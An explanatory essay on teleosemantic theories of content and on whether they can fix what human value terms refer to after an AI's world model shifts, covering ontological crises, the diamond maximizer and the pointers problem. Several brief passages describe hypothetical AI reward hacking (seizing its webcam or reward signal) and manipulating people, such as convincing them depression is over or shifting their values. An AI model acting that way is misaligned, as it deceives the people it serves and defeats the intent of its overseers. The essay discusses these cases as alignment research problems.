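# Teleosemantics and the reference of human value terms when an AI's world model changes

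## Why a change of world model puts the reference of value terms in doubt

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind which hold that what a thought or symbol is about depends on its function. That function depends on a history of selection, much as hearts have the function of pumping blood because doing so kept the owners of earlier hearts alive. Philosophers developed these theories to explain how a physical thing, such as a brain state, can be about something else. *Teleosemantics!* (Demski 2023) recommended them to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. On Demski's version, a symbol means whatever some optimization process has shaped it to reflect accurately.

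People evaluate and choose using concepts such as health, suffering, person and wrong (value concepts, for short). An AI learns the words for these concepts within one model of the world, and a capable AI will probably replace that model with a better one. It is then unclear what the words refer to. Teleosemantics could give alignment researchers an answer that does not depend on which model the AI holds, because it ties meaning to history. No established body of work defends this proposal in full. Philosophers and alignment researchers have mostly worked separately, and connecting their work takes some reconstruction.

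### World models, goals and reference

A world model is something an agent has learned that represents part of its surroundings and helps it predict or choose. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) stresses that the model need only represent part of them. A weather model leaves out nearly everything about the atmosphere except what bears on the forecast, and two good models of the same place may divide it up quite differently. A model's ontology is the set of objects, properties and variables it uses to describe the world. (Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists, but here it means only an agent's own inventory.) An ontology shift happens when an agent revises or replaces its ontology as it learns.

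An agent can learn a world model without engineers building one in. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to generalize across goals with several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and gives an algorithm that recovers the model from the agent's choices. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to environments that are partly random and only partly visible to the agent. So a system's ontology can shift even if nobody ever wrote down a list of objects for it.

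The agent also has a goal, which theoretical work usually represents as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible state of the world. The agent picks the action with the highest expected number. This is an idealization, but it has some empirical support. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that as language models grow, their preferences run in circles less often (choosing A over B, B over C, and then C over A), and a utility function describes their choices more accurately. This does not show that the networks store such a function.

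Reference is the relation between a term or concept and the things it is about, which are called its extension. The extension of "cat" is all the cats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) describes a dispute over how words refer to things and includes an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Someone who knows only that Feynman was a physicist can still ask who Feynman was, and the question is about Feynman and no other physicist. If that is right, speakers can refer to a thing without being able to say what singles it out. A word might then keep its referent while its users, or an AI that learned it from them, change their minds about nearly everything else.

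### Ontological crises

De Blanc (2011) named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Let O₀ be the set of states in an agent's old model and O₁ the set in its new one. The programmers wrote a utility function U: O₀ → ℝ, which assigns a number to each state in O₀. Once the agent believes that O₁ describes the world better, it has to rank the states in O₁, but U is not defined on them. The agent therefore has no basis for a plan until something assigns those states a utility.

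The paper's example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It uses classical physics to compute temperature from the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly bounded objects and may not appear at all, so the agent no longer has the input for this calculation. Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) imagines a household robot that collects loose change and whose model contains coins, furniture and people. A prankster replaces this model with particle physics. The utility function then receives particles instead of coins and the software crashes, which is one of the better outcomes because a crashed robot does no harm.

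One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, because camera data keeps its format whatever the agent believes about physics. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, has a goal of this kind, since it maximizes a reward signal it receives as input. De Blanc reasonably finds this approach unsatisfactory. The builders wanted a warm room and the signal is only a proxy for it, so an agent that learns to manipulate the signal can leave the room cold.

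People seem to go through ontological crises too, though writers disagree about which experiences count. The LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological crisis* gives loss of religious faith as a clear case. Wei Dai doubts this, arguing that a world of selves, other people and dumb matter is not very different from the same world with gods added. Dai finds pain a harder case. In everyday thought, pain attaches to a person like a label, but a list of particle positions and velocities contains no such label. On Dai's account, people have not solved this problem. They keep the everyday model, leave their values attached to it, and use physics for particular calculations. This works as long as they still plan with the everyday model, but Dai does not expect it to work for copied or merged minds.

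### The diamond maximizer

The standard worked example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital. An agent has a goal with no moral subtlety, which is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent is assumed to have unlimited computing power and no rivals, which removes most other problems but leaves two.

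The programmers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of. They can say that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons and that a proton is made of quarks, but quarks may themselves be made of something unknown.

Even programmers who had a complete physics might be unable to find the diamonds in the agent's model, because they may not know how it represents them. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary computer programs that take in its motor outputs and return predicted sense data. One of these programs may well simulate the Earth atom by atom, but the predicted sense data is the only part anyone knows how to interpret, and there is no general rule for getting a count of carbon atoms from arbitrary code. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds does not help, because it can get those by taking control of its webcam.

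Arbital isolates the effect of an unknown substrate with an example in which the agent's model is perfectly readable. Suppose that programmers who know atomic but not nuclear physics build a variant called AIXI-atomic, and that every hypothesis it can consider is a universe of classical atoms. Its internal code represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other 6s. Suppose also that the simulated physics reproduces everything the programmers have observed so far, and that each simulated universe contains one computer on which the agent runs, with a fixed rule that turns simulated light at the webcam into camera data.

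Then the agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and would go on counting those. Working out what a goal stated in the old ontology refers to in the new one is called rebinding. AIXI-atomic cannot do this, because its hypotheses include no universe of protons and quantum fields. It has to explain the results with classical atoms, and the simplest explanation left is an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the output to the webcam. On that hypothesis, the laboratory and everything else the agent seems to see are inside the simulation, and the utility function can count only things outside it as diamonds. So the agent chooses actions for their expected effect on the amount of diamond in a hypothetical outer universe. Arbital leaves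 open what the agent would actually do, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds in the real universe.

An agent that gives zero probability to every universe made of quarks behaves exactly like an agent that gives all those universes the same utility. Nobody could therefore tell from such an agent's behavior whether it is mistaken about the facts or has a peculiar goal.

Arbital reports no candidate formula for rebinding, although de Blanc offers one for small finite models. It translates the old utility function through a map between the states of the old model and those of the new one. The agent could fall back on consulting its programmers, but this fails if its instructions identify programmers as things made of carbon atoms, because then it cannot find them in the new model either.

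Nobody is going to build AIXI-atomic, and physics may have no more surprises that large. The article's more practical case is ordinary agents with limited computing power, which would model the world at several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. Such an agent is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovers any new physics, and that change alone is enough to break a goal written for the old representation.

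A critic in the comments under the article goes further and calls the problem an artifact of the toy example. The critic argues that no one should write the link between "diamond" and a model by hand, because an AI will have learned the word from experience and can relearn it the same way under the new physics. This objection has come to look stronger with time, since language models learn words from text without being given a definition by atom type. It does answer the version of the problem that relies on a hand-coded goal. But relearning the same meaning requires a standard for what counts as the same, and the old examples may fit several candidate meanings, as carbon-14 shows for "carbon" and chimpanzees show for "person". Which candidate the word meant all along is a question about reference, so the problem mostly reappears when the AI relearns the word.

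### The pointers problem

With diamond, the programmers could at least state the goal in their own terms. Human values pose a harder problem, for a reason that Wentworth (2020) gives in *The Pointers Problem*. The argument starts from latent variables, the quantities that a model infers and never observes directly. Eyes receive light, and from it a person infers trees, cars, other people and their moods. Nearly everything people value is inferred in this way.

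People also value things themselves, not their own estimates of them. Someone whose friend vanished ten years ago may want the friend to be living happily, even though they may never find out. An AI that misses this distinction can get people's values badly wrong. In the essay's example, an AI shows a person pictures from various possible worlds and learns from how the person ranks them. A genocide in an obscure country will mostly not appear in the pictures. If mass graves appear in a few news photographs and the person ranks those worlds low, the AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

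So the AI should serve the true value of the variable and ignore the estimate. But the variable belongs to the person's model, which may be wrong. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The general problem is to say what, if anything, in the world or in another agent's model corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "corresponds" means. An AI that plans with the person's model inherits its errors and predicts badly, but the AI's own, better model may not contain the variable the person cares about.

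*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski 2021) gives a version of the ghost example that is harder to dismiss with the reply that if there are no ghosts, none are unhappy. In this version, people explain honesty, diligence and the ban on killing relatives by what pleases the ghosts of their ancestors. When they learn that there are no ghosts, they could keep the rules and drop the explanation, drop the rules as well and keep only pleasure and beauty, or try to work out what they would have valued anyway. They do not trust their first reaction to settle the question. This tells against Dai's view that deleting one kind of entity causes a mild crisis, because a person may not know what to care about even if every other entity in their world model stays the same.

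Demski's other case is closer to the value terms people use. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a cluster of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI models all of these phenomena and the links between them, but has no variable for depression. It might help patients far more than a doctor could. But if people simply ask it to end depression, it could try to convince them that depression is over, or it could fall back on the cruder human model and treat patients less well than it knows how to.

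Forecasts differ on how often such mismatches will occur. Wentworth expects at least some human variables to have counterparts in an AI's model. Trees, for example, recur all over the planet, and examining one helps to predict the next, so even an alien with a radically different model could notice the pattern. According to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on AI risk, expects the ontologies of AIs to grow more alien as the systems become more powerful, until any translation of human values fails under pressure. Trees are an easy case, because a good predictor has an obvious use for a variable that tracks them. It also has an obvious use for a variable that tracks what people call wrong, since that helps to predict people. But what people call wrong is their estimate of what is wrong, and it is much less clear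 whether a predictor needs a variable for what is wrong itself.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

The question "Does the AI know what we mean by suffering?" could mean at least three different things, and answering one can leave the others open.

The question of reference is what the human term "suffering" refers to. It concerns people, their words and the world, and it would arise even if no AI existed. The question of location is where in the AI's new model, if anywhere, that same thing is represented. A chemist can settle what "diamond" refers to and be no closer to finding diamonds in one of AIXI's programs. Conversely, engineers might find a variable that rises and falls with what people call healthy, and still need to know whether "healthy" refers to what the variable tracks or to something that usually accompanies it. The question of motivation is whether the AI will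 pursue what people value. Knowing what a term refers to doesn't ensure this, since torturers know what pain is and still inflict it. Demski adds that an AI that has translated human values correctly, but remains uncertain about some of them, may have an incentive to manipulate people into values that are easier to satisfy.

Teleosemanticists claim to explain reference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, their theories mainly address what gives a mental representation its content, for instance why all cats and only cats belong in the extension of the concept "cat". They do not usually explain how a thinker grasps or understands a meaning. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, states the goal as a schema: something is a representation with content P if and only if it meets a condition C, where C must not mention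 meaning or aboutness. Teleosemanticists specify C using facts about selection and function.

In teleosemantics, the facts that fix a term's reference lie largely in the past, which appeals to anyone worried about ontology shifts. If history fixes what "suffering" refers to, an AI cannot change the referent by adopting a new physics or psychology, but can only describe it in better terms. This conclusion about AI is an inference from the theory, which its defenders built for other purposes, and it holds only if value concepts have the right sort of history.

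Teleosemantics can indirectly help locate what a value term refers to in an AI's new world model, by specifying what to look for. It might do more if training gives the AI's internal states functions of their own. But the theory doesn't by itself motivate the AI to act on the value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explicitly treats functional norms as descriptive: a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin is malfunctioning, but without further premises this implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. Similarly, an AI could accept a complete and correct teleosemantic account of "suffering" without having any goal of reducing suffering.

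## How normal conditions fix what a representation is about

Teleosemanticists explain content in two stages. They first say what gives a thing a function, then how a representation's content depends on functions.

### Functions as selected effects

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Doctors find the sound useful, but only pumping is the heart's function. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a formula that distinguishes the two effects by whether they explain why hearts exist. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the function of X is Z if and only if (1) Z is a result of X's being there, and (2) X is there because it does Z. Pumping meets both conditions, but thumping meets only (1), since it doesn't explain why animals have hearts.

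The formula handles malfunction badly. A heart too diseased to pump fails condition (1), so by the formula pumping is not its function and it is not malfunctioning. Condition (2) is also too permissive. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. He is still holding the pole because holding it electrocutes him, so the formula makes electrocution the function of his grip. Wright conceded the point and later required the effect to be a benefit.

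*In Defense of Proper Functions*, by the philosopher Ruth Millikan (1989), adds that Wright's "because" is obscure. Wright denied that condition (2) is a claim about what earlier Xs did, but never explained how X's doing Z now could cause X to be there now. Millikan's own definition refers explicitly to the past. Roughly, an item has F as a proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that did F partly because of the copied features, and it exists because they did F. ("Proper" here means "own".) An item can also get a function from the device that made it. If the device's function is to do F by producing items of a certain sort, those items have F as a derived proper function.

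Karen Neander gave a narrower definition in 1991, for physiology alone. On this definition, the proper function of a part of an organism is to do whatever earlier parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, including through relatives (their inclusive fitness), and so caused natural selection to favor the genes responsible for the part. Neander (1991) also disagrees with Millikan about method. Neander thinks philosophers should analyze the concept biologists use, whereas Millikan offers a theoretical definition, like "water is H₂O", which people don't need to know to use the word correctly. For value concepts, the difference in scope matters more than the difference in method. Millikan intends the broader definition to cover customs, tools and words as well as organs, and a theory limited to genes would explain little about a concept that people pass on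 by teaching.

Neither definition requires an item to be able to perform its function. A diseased heart has the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped, and a can opener that can't open any can is still a can opener. This is the definitions' main advantage over a rival account by the philosopher Robert Cummins, which defines a part's function as what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. On his account, a part that can't contribute anything has no function, while clouds have one because they produce rain within the water cycle. Millikan accepts this notion of function as useful to scientists but points out that clouds have no purpose, and that a cloud that yields no rain is not defective.

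A trait can also lose its function. Natural selection once favored the forelimbs of the penguin's ancestors for flight, but flight is no longer the function of a flipper. Some philosophers therefore hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function, including selection that preserves the trait by removing harmful mutations. On this view, an old concept has whatever function has recently kept it in use, which may not be the one that first made it spread.

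### How functions make error possible

Philosophers of mind care about defective hearts because they need to explain mistaken thoughts. On a crude causal theory, a representation is about whatever causes it, so no use of it could be mistaken. Someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street may take it for a cat. But since paper caused the cat-representation, paper would belong to its extension, and the person would have made no mistake.

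If the cat-representation has the function of corresponding to cats, then paper can trigger it without changing what it is about, just as a diseased heart can fail to pump without acquiring a new function. The two cases differ in that a misrepresentation need not involve a broken part. A person with healthy eyes and a healthy brain may mistake paper for a cat in poor light. Hearts and representations are alike only in that their functions depend on what earlier hearts and representations did, so a present failure, whatever its cause, cannot change those functions.

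This allows for error but doesn't yet explain why the representation should correspond to cats rather than something else. To explain that, a theorist has to specify which part of the history matters.

### The honeybee's dance, step by step

Millikan's theory is the best-known form of consumer-based teleosemantics, on which the content of a representation depends mainly on how other systems use it. The standard example is the waggle dance, a figure-eight movement that a honeybee performs in the hive after finding nectar. Other bees watch the dance before they fly out to forage. The time the dancer spends waggling corresponds to the distance of the nectar, and the angle of the dance corresponds to its direction. In an example from *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018), two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun.

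Suppose a bee waggles for three seconds at 40 degrees to the right of vertical and, for simplicity, that each second corresponds to 200 metres of distance.

Millikan's account starts from two systems that evolved together, a producer that makes the representation and a consumer that uses it. In the bee dance, the producer is the dancing bee and the consumer is the mechanism in a watching bee that turns the dance into a flight. The consumer doesn't have to interpret the dance in any richer sense. When a representation stays inside one animal, the producer may be a sensory mechanism and the consumer a motor mechanism, although the division is less clear in such cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

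The consumer's function is an ordinary selected effect. The flight mechanism presumably exists because earlier mechanisms of its type got bees to nectar.

The third step is to explain how they did so. On the occasions that mattered for selection, a bee watched a dance, flew in a direction and for a distance that depended on the dance, and found nectar there. Millikan calls this kind of account a normal explanation. It has to include the nectar, because the flight alone doesn't explain why flying to that spot provided food.

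The explanation also has to cover short dances and long ones, at every angle, so it needs a rule that pairs each dance with a place. Millikan calls this rule a mapping. If t is the waggling time in seconds and θ the angle from vertical, the simplified rule is:

M(t, θ) = there is nectar 200 × t metres away, at angle θ from the direction of the sun.

Foragers succeeded in the normal way when the condition given by M held. A dance's content is the condition that M gives for it. For the dance above, the content is M(3, 40° right), the condition that there is nectar 600 metres away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun.

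Sinclair (2012), in *Metaethics, Teleosemantics and the Function of Moral Judgements*, states the general principle that a state has descriptive content p if its function is to guide consumers in fulfilling their own functions, and p is the normal condition for them to do so. The dance also has the function of sending bees to the nectar, which gives it directive content. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that some representations have both descriptive and directive content at once.

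Because the rule is general, it assigns content even to dances that no bee has performed. Perhaps no bee has waggled for exactly 2.37 seconds at 71 degrees, but a bee that did so tomorrow would represent nectar 474 metres away at that angle. The history of the system of dances and the mechanisms that use them fixes this content. This matters for extending the theory to people, who constantly think things that nobody has thought before.

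### Why "normal" does not mean usual

A normal condition is one we must cite to explain how items of a type performed their function on the past occasions that led to their selection. It can be very rare. Very few sperm fertilize an egg, but the presence of an egg is a normal condition for a sperm's function, since sperm still exist only because some past sperm met an egg.

The same goes for accuracy. Suppose only one dance in five had ever been right, but bees that followed dances still brought home more nectar than bees that searched at random. Nectar would have been at the indicated place on only a fifth of the flights that followed a dance, but on nearly all of those that succeeded because of it. Those successful flights explain why the dance survived, so its content would be the same as if every dance had been right.

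Millikan argues that the normal conditions for a mouse's dispositions are those under which such dispositions actually helped mice to survive. They aren't the optimal conditions, because the best world for a mouse has no cats in it. No statistical reading of "normal" would work either. Average conditions in the universe are those of nearly empty space close to absolute zero. Average conditions on Earth are no better as a standard, since being underwater is normal for a shark but not for a mouse. The standard also can't be the conditions that mice are usually in now. If someone threw every mouse except one, called Amos, into outer space, it would become normal for a mouse to explode, and Amos would be disposed to explode under normal conditions without having changed at all.

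When the normal conditions hold, success is likely but not certain. *Bargaining and descriptive content* (Bergman, 2021) explains that without them, success depends on luck. A bee might follow an inaccurate dance and happen upon a different patch of flowers on the way. That flight feeds the hive, but not in the way earlier flights did, so it has no bearing on what the dance is about.

An AI system that learns value terms from text learns how often people call various things healthy or wrong. If teleosemantics is right and normal conditions are read historically, those frequencies do not settle what the words refer to, and in principle most uses of a word could be mistaken. This is welcome to anyone who wants an AI to promote what is actually healthy rather than what people call healthy. But it also rules out an easy test, because a survey of present usage cannot confirm a claim about the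 past conditions in which a concept was useful.

### Leaving out oxygen and distant causes

To forage successfully, a bee needs nectar, oxygen and roughly the same gravity as in the past. These conditions held on every successful past flight, so a careless version of the theory would imply that the bee's dance means that there is nectar at a certain place, that the air contains oxygen and that gravity is normal.

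Millikan excludes such background conditions by requiring the mapping to be differential, meaning it must pair different representations in a system with different conditions. If the dancer had waggled for two seconds instead of three, the nectar would have had to be 400 metres away instead of 600, but the oxygen requirement would have been the same. No dance therefore represents oxygen, even though every flight requires it.

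Some unwanted conditions do vary with the dance. In the normal case, the dancer has recently visited the place its dance corresponds to, and a different dance would go with a different visit. Rain may also have fallen there in spring, without which the flowers would not have bloomed. Differential mapping does not exclude these conditions, but Millikan also requires the explanation to be the most proximate one. Given that there was nectar 600 metres away, the forager's success can be explained without mentioning the dancer's visit or the spring rain. Those are earlier causes, which explain how the dance came to be accurate or how the nectar came to be there.

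Shea describes the requirement a little differently, as a preference for the least detailed normal explanation of the particular behavior a representation prompts. This leaves out gravity and the workings of the bee's nervous system. Each kind of dance prompts a different flight, so the explanation must still be detailed enough to tell those flights apart. "There was nectar somewhere near the hive" is less detailed than "there was nectar 400 metres away toward the sun", but it cannot explain why bees that flew 400 metres did better than bees that flew 100.

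These restrictions still allow the absence of poison and the absence of predators to count as part of the content. Poisoned nectar would not have nourished the hive, and predators waiting by the flowers would have stopped many bees from returning. Both conditions concern the particular place that the dance maps onto, and neither is a remote cause. Whether the dance represents safe nectar or just nectar seems to depend on whether its consumer has the function of feeding the hive or only of finding nectar. Bergman proposes that, once the function is settled, every specific and proximate normal condition for performing it should count as part of the content, but neither restriction determines what the function is.

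### False dances

Suppose the bee performs the same dance, three seconds at 40 degrees to the right, but there is no nectar at that spot. A disease may have disturbed the bee's movements, so that it waggled for three seconds when the nectar was only 400 metres away. Or the bee may have danced correctly, but other insects had emptied the flowers while it was flying home. The dance is false in both cases because M gives a condition that the world doesn't meet, but the bee malfunctioned only in the first case.

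A bee that follows a false dance does what its ancestors did but finds nothing. This one failure doesn't change the mapping, because its ancestors' flights had already established it. If false dances became so common that following them no longer benefited the bees, natural selection might in time alter the dance or the response to it, and a new mapping could replace the old one.

A representation can also be true when the action it guides fails. If a bird eats a forager on its way to nectar, the flight fails, but the dance that guided it was still true if the nectar was exactly where the dance indicated.

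The same account applies to signals that mislead systematically. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, discusses a fungus that makes infected male cicadas give the wing-flick with which females signal to males, which attracts healthy males and spreads the infection. Some predatory female fireflies copy the flashes of another species to lure its males and eat them. Males of the prey species respond to those flashes because doing so led earlier males to mates. On Millikan's account, the fake signals are therefore false, even if they always produce the effect that benefits the predator. Young vervet monkeys make an honest mistake when they give the eagle alarm call in response to birds that are not raptors.

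This procedure doesn't depend on how a bee conceives of nectar, if at all. The content is a condition in the world. Bergman notes that teleosemanticists use "content" to mean something like correctness conditions, and don't distinguish between two descriptions of the same condition. A chemist could describe the nectar as a solution of particular sugars from a flower's glands without changing what the dance is about. An ontology shift wouldn't change the content either.

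On this theory, introspection has no special authority. Most teleosemanticists think that people are no more expert about the nature of their own thoughts than about the nature of water. Millikan even denies that people's conscious intentions are simply given to them, since what a person intends depends in part on a history that introspection can't reveal. So people's answers about what they mean by "health" would be evidence about what the word refers to, but they could be wrong.

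### From dances to beliefs

A human belief has many kinds of consumer, whereas a dance has only one. In an example of Millikan's that Sinclair quotes, a person believes that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. The person's decision-making uses the belief to keep off the rain, while their reasoning uses it to work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. These uses have different functions, but both succeed in the normal way only if there is an umbrella in the closet, so the belief has a single content. Sinclair points out that it would not have a single content if the uses required different conditions.

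That proviso could be a problem for value concepts. Patients, doctors and insurers all use judgments about health, for instance, and it isn't obvious that one condition explains why those judgments work for all three groups.

Another difficulty is that "health" is only a component of thoughts such as "this child is in good health", and it is the whole thought that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes theories that give content directly to whole beliefs and desires from combinatorial theories, which start with the parts and derive the content of the whole from how they are put together. Asking for the reference of a single value term fits more naturally with a combinatorial theory. But philosophers disagree about which concepts are simple enough to get their content directly from a history of selection and which ones people build out of others. Kim Sterelny,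 who supports teleosemantics, applies it only to innate representations and expects it to run into "appalling difficulties" with human beliefs and desires.

### Content from causes

Informational teleosemantics, sometimes called input-based, starts with how a representation is produced. Fred Dretske's version begins with indication. An event of type R indicates a condition C if, given certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is one. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only visitors ring doorbells. If people began making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them, a ring would no longer indicate that someone is there.

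Indication alone leaves no room for error, because R cannot occur without C. Dretske therefore says that R represents C when some process recruited R to control a movement because R indicated C. R may later occur without C, and it then fails to perform its function. In one of Dretske's cases, a light indicates that there is a peanut on the right, and an animal learns to reach to the right when the light comes on. The animal was rewarded because there was a peanut on the right, so this is what its new internal state represents.

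The demand for a probability of one is hard to meet. If any dances were false while the honeybee's dance was evolving, then dances did not strictly indicate nectar, and natural selection cannot have favored them for indicating it. Dretske might reply that the false dances occurred when the background conditions failed, but it is hard to specify those conditions except as the ones in which bees dance accurately. On Millikan's account, the dance only had to be accurate often enough for bees to benefit from following it.

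Millikan also doubts that anything could have the function of maintaining a correlation. Her visual system, for example, can hardly have the function of making other people's visual systems represent red only when red things are present. This objection counts against Dretske's formulation more than against the general idea that causes matter to content.

Neander's later work still uses causes to explain what a state represents, but doesn't require a perfect correlation. A sensory system has the function of producing a certain state in response to a certain kind of thing because it was selected to do so, and the state represents that kind of thing. Withrington calls this a stimulus-based theory, in contrast with Millikan's benefit-based one.

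For the honeybee, the theories give much the same answer, because the nectar that sets off the dance is also the nectar that rewards the foragers. They disagree about a thought experiment by the philosopher Paul Pietroski. In it, a mutation gives some members of a color-blind species, the kimu, a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red and that they enjoy. These kimu climb the nearest hill each morning to see the red of the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason.

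On Millikan's theory, B represents a place with few or no snorf, since the absence of snorf explains why climbing the hill helped the kimu survive. On Neander's theory, it represents red, which is what the mechanism responds to. Pietroski finds the reference to snorf hard to believe. A kimu today may never have seen a snorf and might not recognize one, and it would eagerly walk toward a red flag planted among a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts the conclusion and replies that what causes a representation need not be what it represents. A tortoise can't see that a plant is nutritious, but it may still represent the plant as food.

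An AI that wanted to give the kimu what B represents would give them red things if it followed informational teleosemantics and safety if it followed consumer-based teleosemantics. The choice between the theories therefore matters to alignment researchers, especially where people respond to one thing but have benefited from another. Bergman suspects that the difference doesn't matter for moral judgments, partly because Sinclair reaches the same conclusion about them using either theory, but says there isn't space to argue this in detail. Sinclair is more cautious and regards it as an open question whether the two theories always give the same answer.

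Withrington combines the requirements, so that what an animal signal represents must both have made the receivers' response beneficial and be among the signal's normal causes. This is meant to match the contents that biologists assign to signals on independent grounds. A drawback is that a value concept could have no content if what prompts people to apply it is never what made applying it useful.

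### Shea's account without consumers

Nicholas Shea keeps the link between content and past success but does not rely on Millikan's consumers, because brains rarely contain a separate part that takes in a representation and produces behavior. Many representations interact, signals run backward and sideways as well as forward, and one stage often outputs further representations.

Shea starts instead with what a system as a whole achieves. Shea calls an outcome a task function if the system brings it about reliably across a range of circumstances and some process has stabilized it. That process may be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism alive. Shea then asks which relations between internal states and the world explain how the system achieves the outcome.

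One such relation is correlation, in a much weaker sense than Dretske's, since the internal state only has to make the outside condition more probable. Another is structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states match relations in the world, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. Shea applies structural correspondence to the cells in a rat's hippocampus that are active at particular locations. If these cells misrepresent where the rat is, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and fails to reach its food.

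Any internal state correlates with many things, so Shea holds that only the relation that directly explains the system's success determines what the state represents. A cell's activity may correlate with a pattern of light on the retina as well as with food. If the light matters to the animal's success only because it is a sign of food, it explains that success indirectly, and the cell represents the food.

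| Account | What it takes as input | What it returns as content |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | The consumer's function and the explanation of its past successes | The condition that the representation had to map onto for the consumer to succeed in the normal way |
| Dretske | What a state indicated when selection or learning recruited it to control movement | The condition that the state has the function of indicating |
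| Neander | The kind of cause that a sensory system has the function of responding to | That kind of cause |
| Shea | Stabilized outcomes, and the correlations or correspondences that help the system reach them | The condition whose relation to the internal state directly explains the success |

Shea's account looks better suited to neural networks than Millikan's, because it does not require finding a consumer inside them. But Shea deliberately sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, and his book does not deal with concepts in the ordinary sense. So even if the account gives the right results for rats, it cannot be applied directly to what people mean by "suffering".

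### Which kinds of selection count

The honeybee's dance gets its content from natural selection acting on genes over many generations. If only genetic selection counted, teleosemantics could explain little about the concepts people learn. Sinclair lists two broader options, which are to include traits that spread by social learning and to include selection among traits within one individual's lifetime. All three kinds of selection require that earlier instances of a type did something that explains why the type continued to survive and spread.

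Millikan applies the idea to public language. *The Language-Thought Partnership* (2014) compares the social processes that keep forms of language in use with the genetic selection of bee dances and danger signals. For example, indicative sentences function roughly to produce true beliefs in hearers, and imperatives to produce compliance. If hearers never gained anything by believing what people told them, they would presumably stop believing them, and speakers would lose their reason for using indicatives. A word such as "healthy" could get a function from these social processes without any gene for it.

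The clearest case of selection within a lifetime is learning from reward, as with the light and the peanut. An animal tries many movements, and those that bring rewards become more frequent. Millikan counts this as selection in its own right. Garson, another philosopher of biology, would extend selection to cases where some items persist and others disappear without anything being copied. These could include connections between neurons.

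Learned representations might also inherit their functions from the mechanisms that produce them. Shea gives the example of a baby, Zeb, who learns to recognize his father, Abe. Natural selection has presumably given babies a mechanism for recognizing whichever people they spend time with. When this mechanism produces a representation of Abe's face, that representation gets the derived function of tracking Abe in particular.

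This works because the inherited mechanism has a fairly specific function. Shea doubts that the same approach works for general-purpose learning. Someone who hears a loon may learn to recognize its song through a mechanism whose only function is to find patterns in what they hear. That function doesn't determine whether the new representation is about loons, this particular loon or a pattern of sound. Much human learning is this general, so a derived function may be too vague to give a learned concept a definite reference.

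Teleosemanticists disagree about which histories can give a representation its function. Nearly all accept that some history is necessary, and on Millikan's definition an exact copy of a person that formed by chance would at first have no functions. But a short history may be enough if it includes learning. For a human value concept, the problem is more likely to be too much history. Genes, culture and personal experience may all have helped to preserve the concept, possibly because of different effects.

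## What value concepts are for, and whether that gives them a referent

To find out what a value concept refers to, a teleosemanticist has to establish what using the concept did for people in the past and what had to be true for it to have that effect. Both are easy to establish for the bee dance. For value concepts, philosophers have mostly studied moral judgments, especially judgments that an action is right or wrong, and they disagree about whether these judgments describe anything.

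Most of this work assumes that the capacity for moral judgment is an adaptation. *Are moral judgements adaptations?* (Pölzler 2017) gives three reasons why it is hard to tell whether this is true, so the results are conditional on that assumption. But Sinclair points out that social learning could also have given moral judgments a function, so the results may not depend on genes.

### Moral signals and broken rules

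Harms (1999), in *The Evolution of Normative Systems*, starts with vervet monkeys, which run up a tree when they hear the alarm call for a leopard. On Harms's account, the call is true in exactly those situations where running up a tree in response used to help. Normally that means a leopard is close enough to be dangerous. If the monkeys also gave the call when a python rustled the grass, and climbing saved them from pythons too, the call would be true of pythons as well. Harms accepts such mixed truth conditions because the situations are grouped by the success of the response and need not resemble one another physically.

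Harms then turns to signals that concern rules. If natural selection gave early humans emotions that led them to help one another, cheats could take the help and return nothing. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that selection then favored indignation, which stops people from helping cheats and frightens some cheats into returning favors. Harms treats this indignation as a corrective signal, whose function is to keep the system of cooperation working the way selection favored.

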